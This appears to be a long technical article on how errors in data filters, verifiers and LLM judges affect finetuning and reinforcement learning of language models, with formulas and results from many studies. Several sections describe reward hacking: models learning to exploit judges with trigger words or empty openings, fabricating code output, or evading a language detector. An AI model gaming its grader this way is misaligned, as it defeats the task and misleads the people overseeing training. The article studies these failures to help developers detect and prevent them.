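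A candidate's answer must first reach a threshold on the same reward used in reinforcement learning. For pointing at an object, this reward falls linearly from 1 at the target to 0 at a distance of 200 units. An LLM critic then checks whether the reasoning is coherent, avoids repetition and draws on what is in the image. Finally, the pipeline favours questions whose surviving candidates agree on the answer, since a lone correct answer may be a lucky guess.

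A critic is especially useful for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Suppose the answer check accepts 95% of candidates with sound reasoning and 25% of the others, while the critic accepts 90% and 20%. If their errors are independent, about 86% of the sound candidates and 5% of the others pass both. The odds that an accepted candidate's reasoning is sound are then 17 times the odds before filtering, compared with 3.8 times for the answer check alone.

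The reinforcement-learning model's outputs had become too narrow, so the developers trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model instead. They trained it on the accepted examples, mixed with questions that have direct answers. They ran this cycle only once, so the critic had to catch bad reasoning that, according to *RL-STaR*, should fade over many rounds.

In the second stage of reinforcement learning, Tencent trained two specialists from the new model, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing, and one mostly on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. It then merged the two specialists' parameters. The final model averaged 65.6% on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for a smaller model from the previous generation. Tencent also changed the training data and the underlying language model, so the filter's share of that gain is unknown.

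## How much random filter error training tolerates

Training can tolerate many filter errors if they are random, meaning that outputs of the same true quality are equally likely to be misjudged. How many it can tolerate depends on the training method. A model trained to imitate accepted outputs learns to imitate the bad ones too, so the filter's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good, matters. Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when most accepted outputs are bad, provided the filter is more likely to accept a good output than a bad one.

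### Two classes and unlimited data

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out the simplest case. Every example belongs to one of two classes, and a generator labels it, wrongly with probability p. A filter keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong label with probability ψ, so φ is its TPR and ψ its FPR. A new classifier then trains on the labels that remain. With unlimited data, the result depends on which side of a breakdown point p falls:

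$$p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

If p is below p\*, the new classifier matches the best possible classifier on every test example. If p is above p\*, its accuracy is zero because it has learned to swap the two classes.

Rearranging p < p\* gives (1 − p)φ > pψ. The left side is the share of all labels that are correct and accepted, and the right side is the share that are wrong and accepted. The condition therefore means that more than half of the accepted labels are correct (precision above 50%).

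If a filter accepts 90% of correct labels (φ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.3), the breakdown point, the fraction of wrong labels above which training fails, is 0.75. When 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the filter accepts 270 correct labels and 210 wrong ones, and training succeeds. When 800 are wrong, it accepts 180 correct and 240 wrong, and training fails completely. Without a filter the breakdown point is 0.5, and a filter that rejects every wrong label raises it to 1.

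The switch is abrupt because there are only two classes, so each wrong label cancels a correct one. With unlimited data, even a tiny surplus of correct or wrong labels determines the outcome. In *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024) derived the same breakdown point for limited data, but found that accuracy declines gradually before that point. A developer with limited data therefore needs precision well above 50%, even in this simple setting.

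They also tried something close to the two-class case on an 11-billion-parameter language model. Each training example was a pair of answers, one safer than the other, and they swapped the answers in a random 10% or 50% of the pairs. They then filtered the pairs and added up to 35,000 of them to 5,000 human-labelled ones for DPO. When the filter accepted 90% of correct pairs and 20% of swapped ones, adding pairs made the model steadily safer. When it accepted half of both kinds, the added pairs generally hurt unless there were very many of them. With half the pairs swapped, the first filter has a precision of 82%, while the second is exactly at the breakdown point.

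### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a small transformer trained on 200,000 worked examples to compute eigenvalues, which are numbers describing how a matrix stretches vectors. Its answer was within 1% of the truth for about 20% of matrices. The model could generate accurate answers much more often than it could identify them. When it generated 50 answers per matrix, at least one was that close 60% of the time, but the answer it assigned the highest probability was that close only 19% of the time.

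The researchers then simulated a filter that kept every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones, and trained a new transformer from scratch on the result. Without filtering, the new model did worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had seen. The team calls this model collapse, though the term more often refers to decline over many rounds. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator once p\* reached about 0.65.

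The generator was right 20% of the time, so its error rate was 80%. The paper says 0.65 is close to this rate, as the theory predicts, but the gap is 15 percentage points. At a p\* of 0.65, the simulated filter accepted about 54% of wrong answers, so only about a third of the accepted answers were right, yet training on them still helped. One likely reason is that the wrong eigenvalues vary, so no one wrong answer outnumbers the right one, as a single wrong class can. Many are probably also near misses, which the model can still learn from.

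The second experiment used 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, finetuned on an eighth of this data, generated a summary of every article. Three filters were then used to select from these summaries. One kept the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones, as measured by Rouge-1. The other two kept those with the lowest perplexity, one according to a finetuned Llama-3 and the other according to the Llama-2 generator itself.

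The word-overlap filter worked best. Training on its top eighth of the generated summaries even beat training on all the professional ones. But this filter needs a professional summary of every article, so it shows what good selection could achieve without saving human work.

Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when it selected from Llama-2's summaries, its selections were about as useful for training as random ones. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model better than the generator. A filter needs to recognise which of the generator's summaries are good, which is a different skill from writing better ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that because Llama-3's outputs are less correlated with Llama-2's, its scores were less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's summaries. Llama-2 also tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from.

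Llama-2 wrote one summary per article, so selecting summaries also selected articles and changed the mix of news the new model was trained on. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could distinguish its good summaries from its bad ones. In the eigenvalue experiment, where the model chose between answers to the same problem, selecting by its own confidence didn't help.

Measuring p\* beforehand would have revealed the problem with Llama-3. Feng and colleagues extended φ and ψ to summaries by replacing "correct" with a similarity score between 0 and 1. Ranking the filters by the resulting p\* gave the same order as ranking the finished models by performance. Calculating p\* requires reference answers, but a developer could do it on a small sample before training.

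### Why half isn't enough for open-ended text

The 50% rule relies on the classifier always choosing the more likely label. Given enough data, a classifier trained on 51% correct labels gives the same answers as one trained on 99%. A language model usually samples its outputs instead, so if 49% of its training data is bad, about 49% of its outputs will be too. Any improvement in the filter's precision therefore reduces the share of bad outputs, with no threshold at 50%.

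Always taking the most common answer is again a kind of vote. In mathematics it can tolerate more error than the two-class rule, because a right answer with 30% of the votes wins if the wrong answers are scattered. Summaries have no obvious equivalent, because two good summaries of the same article rarely use the same words. A correct-or-wrong label also leaves out degrees of quality. For example, a summary with one mistaken date may be more useful than an accurate one that misses the point.

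### The sign of J

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for reinforcement learning that doesn't involve precision. The paper analyses GRPO, which normalises each output's reward against the rest of its group.

Suppose the filter's verdict is the reward, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. A good output then earns TPR on average, and a bad one earns FPR. Subtracting the group's average from both doesn't change the gap between them, so dividing by the standard deviation, σ, gives:

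$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Here A is the normalised reward, and J, also known as Youden's index, is the TPR minus the FPR. GRPO makes outputs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If p is now the probability that the model writes a bad output, it changes during training at this rate:

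$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The learning rate η, σ and the last two factors are all positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change. If J is positive, bad outputs become rarer. If it is zero, their share stays the same on average, and if it is negative, they become more common until they dominate. Progress is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because the model then has few outputs of the rarer kind to compare with the rest.

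The formula treats all good outputs as one kind and all bad outputs as another, and averages over random variation in sampling. Rad and colleagues also derive a version with many kinds of each, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests decided whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped the verdicts at random to get the error rates they wanted. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The results below are averages of five runs:

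| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The results follow J closely. Even a filter that missed 70% of correct programs helped, while one slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

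The two filters with a J of 0.3 gave different results, so J alone doesn't determine how well training works. Rad and colleagues say that the difference supports their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict that the filter with no false negatives should do better, and it did worse. The rate equation explains the difference better. At a success rate of 12.8%, the filter with no false positives accepts few outputs, so σ is small and J/σ is 1.56. The filter with no false negatives accepts nearly three-quarters of all outputs, so σ is larger and J/σ is 0.68. False positives should therefore slow learning more than false negatives do when the model is usually wrong, as it was here.

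### Slower learning or a worse model

If J is positive, the equation implies that random errors only delay learning, and that a noisy filter eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that, with the kind of penalty used in RLHF, random errors lower the final accuracy no matter how long training continues. A noisy filter pushes the model less strongly towards good outputs, so the penalty keeps it closer to where it started.

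The accuracy lost to filter error depends on the strength of the penalty. For a model that starts at 20% accuracy and a penalty weight of 1, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of 68% with a perfect filter and 41% with a filter that has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4. With a penalty weight of 0.1, final accuracy is above 99% with either filter.

Real losses vary just as widely. *Checking the Checkers* reports that El Mansouri and colleagues' models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points from random flips. Those runs used a penalty and a fixed training budget but no clipping, a standard limit on how far each update can move the model. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the setup probably explains some of the loss.

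### Flipping whole groups and single outputs

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed, with a small penalty for answers that contained no properly marked code. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they randomly chose, with some probability, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of 16 programs.

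The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 late in training with accurate tests. The average late score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890 with up to 20% of groups reversed. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%.

These small losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and at 5% from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 2.7. The intervals cover only the variation between three to six training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. The drop is clear at higher rates. The best score during training averaged 0.900 with accurate tests, 0.817 with 40% of groups reversed and 0.599 with 50%. Reversing half the groups should leave no information about which programs work, but the model could still learn from the penalty for missing code, which stayed intact.

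Errors in individual outputs did more damage. With 10% of results flipped, the best scores were:

| What the researchers flipped | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| Every result for a whole group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 |
| Every result for a single program | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

The last two rows come from two runs each, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern.

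Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of its normalised rewards. If this happens 10% of the time, the average training signal is 0.9 − 0.1, or 80% of its normal strength, and still points in the right direction. Flipping individual outputs at the same rate leaves at least one error in 81% of groups of 16. If all 16 programs in a group fail every test, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so training ignores the group. Flipping only one program's results gives that program a normalised reward of about +3.9, and the model learns to write more programs like it. These individual errors average out over many groups, but they add a lot of noise to training.

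A filter that judges each output separately will probably make the more damaging kind of error, so the 20% tolerance shouldn't be taken as a safe error rate for a classifier.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with an LLM judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The model trained with it peaked early and fell to 0.652, even as the judge's scores rose. Random errors wouldn't normally produce that divergence, which suggests that the model had learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Each judge was used in only one run and saw only its own model's programs, so the size of the gap between the judges is uncertain.

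### Some models tolerate far more noise

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without noise. When rewards were reversed for half the questions, which lowers J to zero, it didn't learn. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was 0.4 in that case, for which the theory predicts slower progress, not collapse.

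Models seem to tolerate random errors best on tasks they already do well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B still did reasonably well at mathematics after training on random rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully. Both models improved on some simpler logic tasks where they were already strong.

Improvement from random rewards is hard to explain with the theory, since a random reward has a J of zero. The most striking case in *Checking the Checkers* is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with accurate ones. Researchers still disagree about why. The training algorithm may strengthen habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before. Either way, results from Qwen models on older mathematics tests are weak evidence that a noisy filter is good enough, and most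 experiments on noisy rewards use Qwen models.

Random flips may also imitate real filters poorly. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that most automatic checkers give the same verdict each time they check the same answer. They replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, so the errors didn't average out. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They also found that at least 16% of the supposedly all-wrong answers in an earlier study, which had reported much less damage, were right.

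### Precision and J compared

Two filters can have the same J and very different precision. Suppose a lenient filter accepts 90% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, while a strict filter accepts 55% and 5%. Both have a J of 0.5. If half of 1,000 outputs are good, the lenient filter accepts 450 good outputs and 200 bad ones, for a precision of 69%. The strict filter accepts 275 and 25, for a precision of 92%. The table adds two other base rates, along with J/σ, the gap in normalised reward between good and bad outputs:

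| Base rate | Precision, lenient | Precision, strict | J/σ, lenient | J/σ, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 55% | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 69% | 92% | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 1.40 | 1.00 |

If half of the model's outputs start out bad, one round of imitation with the strict filter would leave 8% of them bad, compared with 31% for the lenient filter. The lenient filter would need three rounds to reach 8%, even if it made fresh random errors each time. But the strict filter accepts 30% of outputs instead of 65%, so it needs more than twice as many candidates for each example it keeps.

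Imitation can make a model worse even when J is positive. Suppose a student already writes good outputs 80% of the time, and a developer finetunes it on another model's filtered outputs. If the student fits those outputs exactly, its rate would fall to 69% with the lenient filter and rise to 92% with the strict one.

Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs avoids this problem. At a base rate of 10%, four-fifths of the outputs that the lenient filter accepts are bad. But each bad output has a 40% chance of a reward and each good one has a 90% chance, so good outputs still become more common. At a base rate of 50%, the two filters push the model toward good outputs almost equally hard, even though their precision differs by 23 points.

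Precision still affects how fast the model learns. In the table, the strict filter gives a stronger push on hard prompts, where good outputs are rare, and the lenient filter does so on easy ones. A developer could therefore start with a strict threshold and relax it as the model improves, though none of these experiments tested that.

Little direct evidence shows which kind of error is more important to avoid in reinforcement learning. Rad and colleagues advise developers to worry more about false positives, based on the comparison at a J of 0.3. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but their method applied each error to a whole group at once. Either kind of error alone gave every program in the group the same reward and left no training signal, so the experiment couldn't show which kind does more harm.

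## When the filter's mistakes follow a pattern

A filter with a false positive rate of 15% might give every bad output the same 15% chance of passing. It might instead accept every bad output with a certain feature, such as an invented quotation, and reject the rest. The second kind of error is systematic, and training can make it far more common.

The filter in the first table accepted 360 of 400 good outputs and 90 of 600 bad ones. Suppose all 90 contain an invented quotation. A model that imitates the accepted outputs exactly will write good outputs 80% of the time, and every bad output it writes will contain an invented quotation. The filter will accept all of those, so its FPR will rise from 15% to 100%. If it still accepts 90% of good outputs, it will accept 720 good and 200 bad ones from the next 1,000, and precision will fall from 80% to 78%. If the filter's errors were random, it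 would accept only 30 of the 200 bad outputs, and precision would rise to 96%.

The first round still doubled the share of good outputs, so a rising false positive rate doesn't by itself indicate harm. A model that imitates the filtered outputs exactly also keeps the ratio between good and bad outputs that are equally likely to pass the filter. Reinforcement learning can change that ratio. Most experiments on systematic error use reinforcement learning, so they probably overstate the damage from a single round of supervised finetuning.

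### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, by reinforcement learning for 500 steps, with one kind of planted error in each run. A correct checker then graded the models on 500 new questions:

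| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
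| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models first had to stop using the rejected format. In one case the effect was more than a delay, since OLMo finished nine points behind, although random rejections lowered its score by even more.

In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then got better at arithmetic, but for a developer who wanted clear answers in English, the checker's errors would have caused more than a delay.

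False positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every output earned a reward by about step 50. All four answers to a question then usually had the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving.

The two trigger words led to different results because the model used them in different kinds of answers. It put "Certainly" at the start of answers whose arithmetic was mostly correct. When it used "python", it wrote Python-like code and then made up the code's output, in one example giving −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637. Rewarding "python" therefore also rewarded made-up output, and accuracy collapsed.

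Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

S_t is the set of outputs containing the trigger, and A\* is each output's normalised reward from a correct checker. If the model is right 20% of the time overall but 30% of the time when it uses a certain phrase, that phrase has a conditional advantage of about (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.40, or 0.25.

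They then tried about 60 three-token phrases as triggers for OLMo, including these four:

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that appeared with right answers led to plateaus. Two phrases appeared with wrong answers. The more common one caused a collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering, but the rarer one faded before the model could learn to exploit it.

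### Why a smaller error region did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also cut the near-miss region in half, so the checker accepted wrong answers only above the correct one, or only below it. This lowered the initial FPR, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's arithmetic is often off by a few units. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, answers centred on 100 are the most likely to pass, and errors in either direction earn the same reward. If it accepts only 100 to 110, answers centred on 100 fail whenever they are slightly low. Answers centred on 105 pass more often, so training teaches the model to overestimate. This fits the researchers' explanation that a one-sided acceptance region pushes the model towards systematic over- or underestimation.

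### When noise only slows learning

These results show that filter errors can do more than slow learning, even when J (the TPR minus the FPR) starts out positive. The "python" rule accepted every right answer and, at first, few wrong ones, so J started high. Training then drove the FPR towards 100% and J towards zero. The theory treats both rates as fixed, which is reasonable for random errors because a model can't learn to trigger them.

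The theory also roughly holds for patterns that a model can't easily exploit. When the checker accepted any output in a certain length range, the FPR mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. When the word "python" worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. *Checking the Checkers* describes a natural case, in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on separate tests.

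The effect of an error also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so that error did no harm. But accepting near misses, which had only limited the other models' improvement, made this one collapse at most tolerances. It could already get close to the right answer, so the reward did little to train it to be exact.

### Predicting which mistake a model will exploit

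A model can exploit a judge's mistake only if it sometimes produces outputs that trigger that mistake. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's exposure as how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of outputs and passes 63% of the time earns about 6.5 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% and passes 95% of the time earns about 0.7.

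Researchers trained a small model on mathematics against seven judges, using 14 patterns such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but in only six did that pattern also have the highest false positive rate.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared two judges and found that the more accurate one was less safe. The model exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard prompts, but exploited the judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

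Every case of exploitation occurred on hard prompts. The same calculation gives a reason to expect this in filtered pipelines. If a pattern makes up 4% of outputs and passes the filter 63% of the time, it grows to about 13% of the training set when the filter accepts 20% of all outputs, but stays at about 4% when the filter accepts 64%.

Lyu and colleagues had to finetune the model to produce these patterns. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 outputs contained any of them, and without that finetuning, the model never exploited one. A judge with an absurd weakness may therefore be safe to use with some generators but not others.

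### Known patterns in judges and checkers

In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured several biases in early LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24% of the time. When they padded answers by repeating list items in different words, GPT-4 preferred the padded version 9% of the time, and the two other judges 91% of the time. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but the team had too little data to be sure this was favouritism.

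Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with. It affects only comparisons, and showing the outputs in random order makes it much like random error. Length and style are features of the output itself, so a model can learn to produce the ones the filter prefers. The judge Fiedler tested accepted far more of one generator's right answers than of another's, perhaps because it had a preference of this kind.

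Some judges also accept answers with no content. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openings 81% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Some newer judges are much better, but not all. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems, while the later Qwen3.8-27B almost never did.

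Rule-based checkers tend to make the opposite mistake. In mathematics, they rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject right ones written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, their recall fell below 60% on a dataset with more varied answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were right. In the same study, repairing such errors during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5, a modest gain that fits Egashira and colleagues' results for false negatives.

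### Toxicity filters and minority dialects

False negatives can be much more serious when they fall on particular groups of people. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind studied ways to make language models less toxic, including filtering their training data with a toxicity classifier. They found that these methods lowered automatic toxicity scores but also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. When the classifier still gave the detoxified models' outputs high toxicity scores, people often disagreed with it.

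*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu, Pathak and colleagues, reported similar harm that year and traced it to the classifiers' training data. Abusive comments often mention minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse.

Also in 2021, Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined a cruder filter, a list of banned words that developers had used to clean a large web dataset. It removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6% of those in White-aligned English. If this filter were applied to model outputs, the finetuning data would contain far fewer examples in African American English, however good they were.

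Current language models still make this kind of error. For example, the classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained flagged comments about border control far more often than people did.

### Overoptimising a reward model

A reward model's systematic errors matter more as selection becomes stricter, because the highest-scoring outputs are increasingly those it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each of them, and tracked the scores that the large reward model gave the language model's outputs.

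The score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, this curve fits it:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence here measures how much the selected outputs differ from the generator's usual ones. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. In the reinforcement learning formula, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

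With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true score is 0.80 at n = 8 and 0.95 at n = 30. It peaks at 1.00 near n = 147 and falls to 0.81 by n = 10,000. On this curve, keeping the best of 30 outputs would be safe, but with a worse reward model the score would peak at a much smaller n. For a yes-or-no filter that accepts a share a of outputs, the KL divergence is log(1/a), so accepting 10% gives about the same divergence as keeping the best of 27.

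Weak judges can fail well before n = 30. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them. Selecting programs by its verdicts raised the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one widened from 20 to 59 percentage points. The experiment involved no training, but a pipeline that used this judge as its filter would have discarded most of the programs with almost no gain in correctness.

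Zhou also used DPO to train a model on its own judgements of school mathematics answers. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge's false positive rate climbed from 65% to 91%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length, which left many wrong answers that the judge could accept. The judge's pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, and the gap was only about 9 points when the model could reason normally.

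Better judges reduce the problem but can't fix bad criteria. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study of medical answers in which a weak judge credited the model with meeting more criteria as training went on. The share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when judges compared answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% of prompts.

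### Combining unlike filters

A second filter helps most when it catches what the first one misses. If two filters each accept 20% of bad outputs, 4% of bad outputs will pass both when the filters' errors are independent, but 20% will when they make the same mistakes.

Judges from different companies often share mistakes. Zhou used a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three did. After training, the panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share rose to 73%, and the model also fooled a fourth judge not used in training. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes.

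Changing what the judge does worked much better than adding judges. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1%. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it made the smallest judge worse on the programming task. It also doesn't carry over directly to summaries, because they have no single answer to write down first.

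Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) combined two filters in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*. Their pipeline generated questions and answers from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia, and recorded the source passage for each. A hallucination filter checked the answer against that passage, while a reward filter scored the answer's general quality without seeing the passage. The researchers had planted flaws in about 20% of the examples.

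With the largest judge, the two filters rejected these shares of the examples:

| Generator size | Hallucination filter only | Reward filter only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.3% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| 4 billion | 6.5% | 38.6% | 21.6% |
| 8 billion | 8.5% | 36.6% | 17.8% |

The reward filter rejected 68–77% of the examples that the hallucination filter rejected, an overlap about 24–41% larger than independent filters would produce. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the rejected sets as largely disjoint because only 28–32% of all rejected examples failed both filters, but that share is low mainly because the reward filter rejected many more examples than the hallucination filter did.

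Many of those extra rejections may be mistakes. On a separate set of dialogues, the reward filter passed only 14–45% of answers that were faithful to their source, depending on the judge. Both filters caught only 23–42% of planted flaws in instruction-following.

The study offers little evidence that using both filters produces a better model. Compared with no filtering, using both raised a measure of word overlap with reference answers from 0.523 to 0.539 for the smallest generator, and by only 0.003 for the other two. The researchers say that differences between filtering conditions may be noise. Using two different kinds of filter is still sensible, but a developer should check what each one adds before accepting the extra rejections.

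### Auditing accepted outputs

A filter's own records can't show how many of its accepted outputs are bad. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases. In one, every accepted output is right, and in the other, some are wrong. If the filter gives the same verdicts in both, training produces identical records, so no monitor that uses only those records can tell the cases apart. In practice, developers can also use outside knowledge, and anyone who reads a few outputs will notice if they all say "Thought Process:". Plausible errors are harder to spot, so somebody has to check the outputs for them.

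Moya and colleagues tested audits on a task of replacing the digits in a sequence. The filter checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the filter accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of accepted outputs during training and used the results to push the model away from accepted errors. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they got by auditing everything.

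Having people audit a quarter of 100,000 accepted summaries at $0.67 each would cost $16,750, compared with $134 for a sample of 200. The small sample can estimate precision, but it has a 13% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of accepted outputs. Developers can reduce that chance by sampling separately from groups where they suspect errors, such as the longest outputs or those on hard prompts.

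Occasional use of a perfect checker also helped in the arithmetic experiments. When Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, the model's progress was delayed but no longer plateaued. They needed to use it every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Retraining the filter on current outputs

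Once an audit finds a pattern, the developer can add examples of it to the filter's training data. In *Checking the Checkers*, a team finetuned a judge on tokens it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed did so again. But a new search found other tokens that the retrained judge wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time.

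A model may also find another weakness after the first is fixed. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a model exploited, the model exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. The retrained filter therefore needs testing on outputs from the current model.

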